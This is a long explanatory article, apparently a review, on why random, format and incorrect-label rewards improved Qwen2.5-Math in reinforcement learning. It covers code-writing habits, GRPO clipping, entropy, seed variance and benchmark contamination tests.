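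The ranking of the random and format rewards depends on when training stops. The format reward was ahead at step 150, but the random reward overtook it in the second half of training. The random reward worked slowly and was still improving the model after step 150, while the format reward had lost about 8 points by the end. Earlier results also put the format reward ahead. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 19.8 points for format rewards and 15.8 for random rewards.

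The size of the gains on the AMC is less certain. The preprint reports 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect-label and random rewards, but these are exactly the MATH-500 gains and are probably a copying error. Its plots do show improvement on the AMC with every reward. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, random rewards took more than 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on the AMC.

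On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, format rewards 10.3, and incorrect-label and random rewards 10.2 each. Ten points is about three problems. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, where ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' release, were further from what Qwen had learned in its original training. The model may also have seen the 2024 problems before.

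The starting score of 49.4 percent was low for this model. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts without any training, and all scored higher. The best, at 68.8 percent, put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports this as a 19.4-point gain over Qwen's own prompt. The random-reward run finished only 2 points above the placeholder prompt's score. Other randomly chosen text did not always help, so the placeholder result shows that the model is sensitive to its prompt, not that meaningless text generally improves scores.

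### Models that did not improve

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with ground-truth rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the more informative rewards, but not with the random or incorrect-label rewards.

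These failures are evidence against a simple software error as the explanation. If a bug had leaked the correct answers into the random rewards, the Llama and OLMo models should have improved too, since both learned from ground-truth rewards. The cause must involve something about the Qwen models or how they respond to this training.

The failures are weaker evidence about what Llama and OLMo could learn under other conditions, because Shao and colleagues used the same settings for every model. Their results show how much settings can matter. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single example, it reached 54.8 percent on MATH-500, but when they tested a model that other researchers had trained by the same general method, it scored 71.2 percent.

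Models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning also responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct barely improved even with ground-truth rewards, perhaps because its earlier training had already produced most of the available gains. Researchers can learn little from a random reward failing to improve such a model, since accurate rewards barely help it either.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that Qwen2.5-Math improves under random rewards when it trains on mathematics questions. It barely improves on MATH and gets worse on the AMC when the questions come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. More broadly, Wu et al. (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that many surprising results of this kind occur only when a model is already well suited to the task, whereas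 standard reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks.

### Python that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues read Qwen2.5-Math's responses to find out what distinguished the model. Before any training, 65.0 percent of its responses on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Shao and colleagues call this "code reasoning".

In one problem, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, followed by "output: 10.816653826391969", as if a computer had run the program. The model had predicted those digits one token at a time, and they were right. It then worked out the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. On another problem, converting 999 to base six, it wrote similar code but predicted 4323 instead of the correct 4343.

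The habit depended on how a question was phrased. When the researchers changed 999 to 1000, the model used almost the same program and got the right answer. When they described the same task as counting objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model stopped writing code. They infer that the model had seen many solutions with code during its original training. This inference is plausible, but it rests on a few examples, and the researchers did not have the training data.

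Four of the ten models wrote code before training. The table gives percentages on MATH-500.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

The preprint gives the first model's accuracy without code as 28.0 percent in one place and 35.0 in another. Only 28.0 fits the overall score, because $0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 = 49.4$. Using 35.0 would give 51.8.

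Responses with code were correct more often than those without it in the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and less often in the other two. The OLMo comparison is very weak because only ten of the 500 responses (2 percent) contained code, and four of those were correct. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap doesn't show that code improved accuracy, because the model may have written code more often for problems it was already likely to solve.

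The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that contained code rose to about 90 percent within 15 training steps for every reward except the random one. With random rewards, it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6 percent. With ground-truth rewards, it later fell as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate.

More frequent use of code can't by itself account for the whole gain. If accuracy with code stayed at 60.9 percent, using code on every problem would add 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards achieved. For the rest, either answers both with and without code must have become more accurate, or code must have suited the problems previously answered without it unusually well.

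### Where the extra correct answers came from

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. The table shows how many more problems in each group the model answered correctly after those steps than before, calculated from their percentages. "Words" means a response without code.

| Reward | Total | Words to code | Words both times | Code both times | Code to words |
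|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +144 | +36 | +62 | +14 | +32 |
| Majority vote | +135 | +68 | +29 | +24 | +14 |
| Incorrect label | +121 | +71 | +18 | +28 | +4 |
| Format | +110 | +83 | +8 | +21 | −2 |
| Random | +78 | +64 | +16 | −9 | +7 |

The preprint reports that problems where the model switched from words to code provided 58.3 percent of the gain on average. These problems provided 82 percent of the gain from random rewards but only 25 percent of the gain from ground-truth rewards, although the two rewards produced fairly similar scores. With ground-truth rewards, the largest improvement came from problems that the model answered in words both times.

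The switch to code may not have caused the improvement even in the random run. The model's accuracy on the problems where it switched to code rose from 24 to 69 percent, but it could also have changed in other ways, such as by finishing more of its answers. Something else did change, because the model also improved on the 33 problems that it answered in words both times, solving 15 of them before training and 31 afterwards.

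Qwen2.5-7B improved by switching the opposite way, from code to words. Its answers in words were more accurate, and 93.9 percent of its average gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. This average covers only the rewards that changed its approach, but the result fits the idea that training can help by making a model use its better method more often.

### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

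Shao and colleagues then directly changed the amount of code in the models' responses. In the simplest test, they did no training and made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2 to 60.4 percent for the 1.5B version. It fell from 41.6 to 22.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8 to 15.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

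This shows that a change of style can raise the score by 15 points without teaching the model anything. It is weaker evidence that code caused the gain, because the Latin placeholder text, which did not mention Python, raised the score by more. The other models' results make the code explanation more convincing, since three of the four models that had used code moved in the direction that their accuracy with code would predict, and OLMo2-7B-SFT also fell slightly, from 21.4 to 18.6. But Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 10 points from the prompt even though it never used code on its own.

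In the second test, a response earned a reward if it contained the word "python", regardless of its answer. Within 20 steps, more than 99 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code. The model's score rose at least as much as it had with the prompt, while models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line improved little.

The same reward almost destroyed the ability of Egashira and colleagues' models to do arithmetic. The difference fits their idea of conditional advantage. Their formula, applied to all of MATH-500 at once, gives $(0.609 - 0.494)/\sqrt{0.494 \times 0.506} \approx 0.23$ for code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But in the arithmetic runs, code replaced correct working.

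The "python" reward shows that training can improve Qwen2.5-Math by encouraging it to write code, without checking any answers. This doesn't show that random rewards work the same way, because a coin toss gives responses with and without code the same average reward.

To exclude code, the third test rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If the gains had come only from code, they should have disappeared.

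- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved.
- With incorrect labels, it improved as much on MATH-500 as before, but less on the AMC and AIME.
- With ground-truth rewards, it still improved.

The incorrect-label result shows that the model can gain on MATH-500 without writing more code. The format result is harder to interpret because forbidding code removes a method that works well for this model. Its score could therefore stay level even if its answers without code improved. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which seems to do worse when it uses code, gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with incorrect labels when code was forbidden. Without that rule, both rewards had made it worse.

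The researchers did not publish such a test for random rewards, and it would be difficult to design one. A coin-toss reward given only to responses without code would no longer be random, because it would train the model to avoid code.

Training can also change habits other than the use of code. Qwen2.5-Math repeats itself more than the Llama and OLMo models, and its answers with code often avoid this problem. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 to every other response. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved, while the other models improved little or got worse. Code may therefore appear to help partly because responses that use it are more likely to reach an answer instead of repeating text.

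### Why an incorrect label still carries information

Incorrect labels added 24.1 points, although the theory of random errors predicts that a model will get worse when J is negative. Shao and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The reward partly works as a format reward, as in Zhu and Kang's runs with wrong keys. Many of the wrong labels are also close to the correct answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning.

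Suppose the label for the earlier fraction problem is 7. Of eight responses, three end in 7, two end in 14, and three never give a final answer. The responses ending in 7 each have an advantage of 1.29 and the other five have −0.77. The update makes 14 less probable, which is a mistake. But the five responses that give an answer have an average advantage of

$$\frac{3 \times 1.29 - 2 \times 0.77}{5} \approx 0.47$$

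compared with −0.77 for the three that don't. The model learns to finish its answers. Since about a fifth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses originally had no extractable answer, this lesson could be worth a lot.

The talk slides for *Spurious Rewards* add a third reason, which is that a few of the "incorrect" labels are variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor missed. Zhu and Kang removed such labels from their data, and training on correct labels then beat training on incorrect ones by 9.0 points on MATH-500, compared with 5.0 in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The training conditions differed, but some of the unexpected benefit of incorrect labels probably came from labels that were in fact correct.

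Results from Qwen2.5-7B are further evidence that incorrect labels carry information. Training on them made the model use less code, which was the right change for that model, while the same kind of reward made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more. A reward that only encouraged code, or only discouraged it, could not have had both effects. The labels seem to favour whichever method more often leads to a plausible answer.

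None of these reasons applies to random rewards, which are as likely to go to a response that never reaches an answer as to one that solves the problem. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which they argue can strengthen a model's existing tendencies even when the rewards contain no information.

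## How a random reward can change a model

Shao and colleagues point out that when rewards are random, if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards. Apart from memorisation of test questions, the possible causes researchers have examined are GRPO's clipping rule, chance differences between runs, and the model's state before training.

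### Zero on average, but not in any one run

If the coin rewards the first four of the eight responses to the earlier fraction problem, those four each have an advantage of 1 and the others have −1. The coin is equally likely to reward only the last four, which reverses every sign, so the two updates cancel. Every other outcome also has an equally likely opposite, so the average update is zero. The average is also zero with a biased coin. Each response still has the same chance of being rewarded, so all eight have the same average advantage, which must be zero because the advantages always sum to zero.

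*Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that if training never consults the answer key, changing the stored answer, say from 14 to 7, would not change any update, given the same coin tosses. Any improvement has to come from the model, the prompts and the algorithm.

A single update still changes the model, making some responses more probable and others less, and the next update starts from the changed model. A series of such updates is a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates. Shao and colleagues' main run made eight updates in each of 300 steps, or 2,400 in all. If these were independent moves of equal size, they would typically carry the model as far as 49 moves in one direction. A steady drift of 2 percent of a random move per update would carry it about as far.

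Drift pushes every run the same way, while a random walk sends runs with different seeds in different directions. Telling them apart therefore takes many runs, and even a positive average gain doesn't prove that the updates are biased. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time, and a random update is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of that answer by 1. The probability becomes either 12.5 or 1.9 percent, for an average of 7.2 percent. Starting from 95 percent, the average falls to 92.8 percent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives the general formula for the average change, which can be positive or negative and depends on the variance of the updates and the curvature of the score.

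Shao and colleagues also tried giving random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. At 0, all rewards were equal and the model didn't change. The other settings, including 0.5, eventually raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points, after a period that the researchers describe as a random walk. The gain at 0.001 is remarkable because only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 responses would contain a reward. That is about one group per step, in which one arbitrary response would have an advantage of 3.87. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would rise in all four only one time in 16, so these gains are weak evidence of drift.

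### How clipping could favour likely tokens

GRPO samples a set of responses and then makes several updates with them, so the model soon differs from the one that wrote the responses. Let $w$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With the usual limit of 0.2, each token contributes

$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

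to the quantity that training maximises, where clip replaces any $w$ outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. If the advantage $A$ is positive, the expression stops growing once $w$ passes 1.2, so the token gives no further push upwards. If $A$ is negative, the downward push stops once $w$ falls below 0.8.

| Probability when sampled | Upward push stops at | Downward push stops at |
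|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | never (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02) | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

The likely token's upper limit is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so clipping can interrupt its fall but not its rise. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel, and its probability tends to increase. The same is true of any token with a probability above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. For the unlikely token, clipping can interrupt both directions, and a full rise followed by a full fall takes it from 0.02 to 0.0192. The limits are reset for each new set of responses, but the token would need 21 full rises in a row to get from 0.02 to 0.85. Updates to other tokens can still move a probability past its limits.

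The DAPO team had already noticed that clipping's upper limit holds back unlikely tokens when rewards are accurate. They proposed raising the limit to encourage exploration, as Interconnects recounts. Shao and colleagues explain the effect of random rewards by the same bias, which would strengthen existing behaviors such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code. Shao and colleagues also found that clipping raised the probabilities the model gave to tokens in its training responses.

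It is less certain that this effect on tokens explains changes in habits such as using code. Suppose a single token decided between code and words, and the probability of choosing code was 0.65 on every question, matching the 65 percent of responses that used it. Clipping would then stop that probability's rise at 0.78 and its fall at 0.52, which hardly favours either choice. The explanation works better if the model strongly preferred code on some questions, with the deciding token's probability already above 0.83.

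### Training without clipping

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off, enlarged the batches so that each set of responses produced only one update, or sampled fewer responses so that they all fit in one ordinary batch. With only one update per set, $w$ is always 1, so clipping has no effect. The run with clipping gained about 21 points and used more code, but none of the three runs without it did the same within 650 steps.

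Two of the comparisons are weaker support than they appear because they changed more than clipping. The ordinary run made eight updates per step, or 5,200 in 650 steps, while the runs with one update per step made only 650, so those models might have changed less even if clipping had no effect. Only the comparison that switched clipping off in the software avoids this problem. When the researchers repeated unclipped training with other seeds, the results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. In their preprint, they therefore leave open other possible causes, but the 2026 abstract omits that caution.

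Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, also attribute the effect to the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with four methods. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of the expected reward or a closely related quantity. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which use shortcuts such as clipping. These results fit a clipping bias, except that GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another, whereas a steady drift should have pushed both runs the same way.

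Oertell and colleagues' clearest evidence for a bias comes from a toy problem with no language model. A program chooses repeatedly between two options that give the same average reward. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, showed no preference. The shortcuts they suspect include clipping and normalisation. But dividing by the standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero, so under random rewards it can't produce a preference by itself.

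Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the gains. They split GRPO's objective into an unclipped part and the correction that the upper clipping limit makes. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. With an assumed clipping rate of 0.1 percent, groups of 16 responses, 4,096 tokens per response and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, they calculate that the unclipped part is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

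However, the calculation compares absolute sizes, and the larger, random part averages to zero. If the correction always pointed in one direction, it would add up in proportion to the number of updates, while the random part would grow only with the square root of that number. The correction would equal the random part after about $17^2$, or roughly 290, updates, which is 36 of Shao and colleagues' steps. The bound therefore shows that clipping changes little in any one update, but not that it changes little over a whole run.

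Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times on the same DeepScaleR problems, using most of Shao and colleagues' settings. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They attribute the difference from Shao and colleagues' results partly to prompts, stating that those experiments left out Qwen's instruction to box the answer. But Shao and colleagues' paper describes using Qwen's official prompt, which contains that instruction, so the prompt may not be the reason.

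Different training settings could also explain some of the conflict with the results of Oertell and colleagues, who used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. With a lower learning rate, a random walk moves the model less far in the same number of steps.

These runs show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, but not whether it makes gains more frequent, which depends on the average over many seeds.

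### Why a more confident model isn't always a better one

Chen and colleagues found that clipping consistently affected entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Clipping limits how much the probability of unlikely tokens can increase, so probability stays concentrated on the likely ones.

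Without clipping, the direction depends on how one-sided the choices already are. For a choice between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, Chen and colleagues show that the average change in entropy after a small update has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.6$, $\Phi$ is about 0.92 and entropy falls. At $\beta = 0.95$, $\Phi$ is about −1.65 and entropy rises, because the probability of an almost certain option can rise only slightly but can fall a lot. $\Phi$ changes sign at $\beta = 0.176$ and $\beta = 0.824$. A trained model gives many of its tokens a probability close to 1, which would explain why entropy rose in the unclipped runs.

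Lower entropy could improve accuracy by making the model give its most common answer more often. Suppose it gives the correct answer to the fraction problem, 14, 60 percent of the time and answers 7 the other 40 percent. Lowering entropy then raises its accuracy towards 100 percent. If the percentages are reversed, the same change lowers accuracy towards zero.

When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder for it than those in DeepScaleR, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data but improved little. In one run, entropy fell while the model settled on a poor policy. Accuracy also rose in unclipped runs where entropy increased, so lower entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to improve.

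They think clipping mainly stabilises training. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. At about step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model also improved, but its accuracy didn't collapse.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

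Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. They call it reward misalignment. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct ones, an accurate checker would give the correct responses a total reward, after subtracting the group's mean, of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. A coin toss gives them zero on average. The expected loss and its variance are

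$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance also falls, from 1 to 0.44. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that accuracy curves are smoother for models that start near 70 percent accuracy than for those that start near 50 percent.

It explains much less well why accuracy rises. The formulas are symmetric, so a model with 2 correct responses in 16 has the same expected loss, 1.75, as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that false positives cause a smaller share of the loss in the stronger model, which does distinguish the two cases. But the loss is measured against an accurate reward, so a smaller loss doesn't mean an improvement over no training at all. The coin-flip reward still gives correct responses an average advantage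 of zero, however strong the model is.

Some stronger models did improve in the experiments. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 32B reasoning model QwQ both gained when trained on the AIME problems with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain on DeepScaleR. Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models got worse. The distilled Llama model's gain shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. QwQ's gain is weaker evidence of this because QwQ and Qwen come from the same developer. These models also differ in many ways besides strength, including their training data and the length of their responses.

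### The same responses and rewards, two results

*Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes a model's current accuracy from its readiness to change. The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved stages, of one 7B OLMo 2 model. The first came from the end of general pre-training, and the second came 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more curated material, including mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. On newly generated arithmetic word problems, the first checkpoint scored 2.5 percent and the second scored 13.5 percent.

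Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination. Within each pair of runs, the two checkpoints received the same responses and rewards. The last column of the table is calculated from the others by leaving the run with the highest final score out of the average.

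| Responses written by | Model trained | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0 | 0.4 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.9 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0 | 11.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set. Reward misalignment can't explain that difference, because the coin flips had rewarded the same wrong responses for both models. The result shows that something about the model matters besides the quality of the responses it trains on. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, whose analysis concerns models that learn from their own new responses.

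The half of the table that uses responses from the mid-training checkpoint is more convincing than the half that uses responses from the pre-training checkpoint. In the pre-training half, a single run that climbed from 13.5 to 80 percent accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average. Without that run, the two models gained almost nothing and hardly differed. In the mid-training half, the advantage remains without the best run.

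Clipping could have had little effect in these experiments, because the software made only one update per group. No tokens were recorded outside the clipping range in an earlier set of 55 runs, and some of those runs still improved. The main runs with random rewards had another possible source of drift, a small added term that lowers the probability of the sampled tokens whatever their reward. Its effect would average out if the software sampled from the model's full distribution, but the software excluded the least likely tokens.

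The gains also don't seem to come simply from increased confidence. The researchers tested each model by taking its most probable token at every step. Making a model more confident in each choice leaves the most probable token the same, so it wouldn't change the answers on its own. The model may instead have learned to lay out its solution more reliably, or to reach an answer within the 96-token limit. The researchers allow that the mechanism could be as superficial as a better way of producing answers.

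### Prompts made of random tokens

In a second experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5 percent, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. Both versions used random rewards and 32 seeds, and the test used real questions.

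The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5 percent, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The version without the instruction changed the model's parameters by a similar amount, so smaller parameter changes don't explain the lack of improvement. The researchers report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A random walk can explain this if the prompt influences which parameters the walk changes. An instruction to solve a problem leads the model to write something like a solution, so the updates change the parameters it uses for solutions. Some of those changes will help by chance. A string of random tokens leads the model to write other kinds of text, and random changes to how it writes that text have little effect on its arithmetic.

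### The best run and the average run

The researchers use such experiments to measure what they call reachability, the highest expected score that a kind of training can achieve from a given model within a fixed budget. They compared many OLMo 2 checkpoints and described three stages. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added an average of 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs finished between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

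That last checkpoint was the most favourable of the twelve they tested from mid-training. The average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three checkpoints. So reaching the third stage doesn't give a model a lasting ability to improve without feedback, and at some checkpoints random rewards made the model much worse.

Many of the paper's charts show the best score among several seeds, which gives a different impression from the mean. In an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, about 11 percent produced a gain. At that rate, the best of 8 runs would show a gain 61 percent of the time, and the best of 32 would do so 98 percent of the time. The researchers state that such a maximum estimates neither the average result nor the limit of what the model can do. They define reachability by the expected score, so the means are the relevant figures.

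A developer who trained with random rewards and kept only the best run would also be selecting for correctness, because finding the best run requires grading the test against correct answers. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information, but that can be enough to pick a model that scores 80 percent over one that scores 13 percent.

### What would separate the explanations

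Several of these explanations can be true together. Random updates make runs diverge, clipping may bias the updates towards likely tokens, and the model and prompt determine whether the resulting changes help. This fits Wu et al.'s finding that such effects occur only in models already suited to the task. Clipping can't be the whole explanation if models improve without it, and neither can a model's current accuracy if two models change differently when trained on the same responses and rewards.

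The largest open question is whether random rewards help on average outside a few favourable models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) reports that only accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5 models on newly generated arithmetic. This seems to contradict the gains on synthetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, but the two papers tested different models, and large gains in a few runs with little change in most would not count as steady improvement.

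To test for a clipping bias, researchers could train one model with and without clipping, using dozens of seeds and the same number of updates, fixed in advance. If clipping causes drift, the average results with and without it should differ. If it only reduces the spread of a random walk, the averages should be close and the unclipped runs should vary more.

The fixed responses in *Probe with Participation Trophies* would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a set of coin tosses as rewards and another with every toss reversed. To a first approximation, the random parts of the changes to the two copies would be equal and opposite. Averaging the two final scores would remove most of the random effect, and any remaining gain would have to come from a bias in the algorithm or from the curvature of the score.

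## Memorised benchmarks and understated baselines

Random rewards carry no information about the correct answers to test questions, but benchmark questions or answers may have been in the model's earlier training data, a problem called contamination. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and the Qwen2.5 models learned from web text that Alibaba collected later. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised some solutions, random rewards might have made it recall them more often. Another possibility is that its starting score was too low, because before reinforcement learning it could already solve more problems than the test counted as correct.

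### Completing questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, which first appeared in July 2025, tests for contamination by giving models only the start of a question. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given the first 40 percent of the text, which stops before any mention of $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

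The researchers repeated this on six tests. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60 percent of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

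This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many of the older problems in training. Guessing explains little of the result. When given 80 percent of the text, both models restored a few AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' release, but when given 60 percent they restored none.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems correctly when given 60 percent of the text, compared with 72.2 percent when given whole problems. The test is weaker evidence that the model remembered the answers than that it remembered the questions, because a model that recalled the question and then solved it could get the same result.

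The paper contrasts Qwen's 53.6 percent on truncated problems with 2.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but this Llama model solved only 1.6 percent of the complete problems under the same conditions. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison because it solved 43.6 percent of the complete problems. It solved 15.0 percent of the truncated ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen kept three-quarters.

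Newer Qwen models show the same signs. Qwen3-8B-Base restored 32.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems, while the version with further training restored 5.8 percent. The further training probably taught the model to respond to text instead of continuing it, so a low score on this test doesn't prove a model is uncontaminated.

### Training on newly generated arithmetic

If random rewards work by drawing out general mathematical ability, they should also help on problems that no model has seen. To test this, the researchers wrote a program called RandomCalculation that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One of its five-step problems is

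$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 0 or 1 would give it almost nothing to learn from. The researchers instead used a reward that depends on how far the model's answer $a$ is from the correct answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

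Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1, 8587 earns 0.50 and 8000 earns 0.47.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. With accurate rewards, its score rose steadily and passed its best-of-16 score from before this training. With random rewards or incorrect labels, the score stayed level or improved slightly and unsteadily, with smaller gains on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made performance collapse.

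The researchers conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment can't support so firm a conclusion, because being new is not the only way RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500. Its problems need long chains of exact arithmetic, and its score measures how close answers are to the correct values instead of the share that are correct. Putting an answer in a box does little to help a model that gets the arithmetic wrong. Random rewards could therefore fail to improve scores on RandomCalculation even if memorisation played no part in the gains on MATH-500.

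A better test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500. LiveMathBench is new but much harder, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7 percent of its problems before training.

Other results show that spurious rewards can produce gains without contamination. Random rewards produced some large gains for OLMo 2 on the synthetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, and Chen et al. saw gains in a distilled Llama model. Wu et al. found similar effects on two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with made-up rules. The models were already capable on those parts, and their checks found no contamination. Contamination could still explain much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500.

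### Looking for stored answers inside the model

Memorisation alone does not explain why Qwen got so many questions wrong before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that spurious rewards switch the model from working out answers to retrieving them. They looked for this switch by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards.

The model processes text through 28 successive layers, each containing a feed-forward block, which many researchers think stores much of what a language model knows. Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal signals into the untrained model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying the signals from feed-forward blocks worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21. They concluded from this and other measurements that layers 18 to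 20 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

To test this, they restored the original weights in some of the trained model's feed-forward blocks. The table gives accuracy on questions they classed as leaked, meaning the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model tested | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
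| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained model | 78% | 50% |

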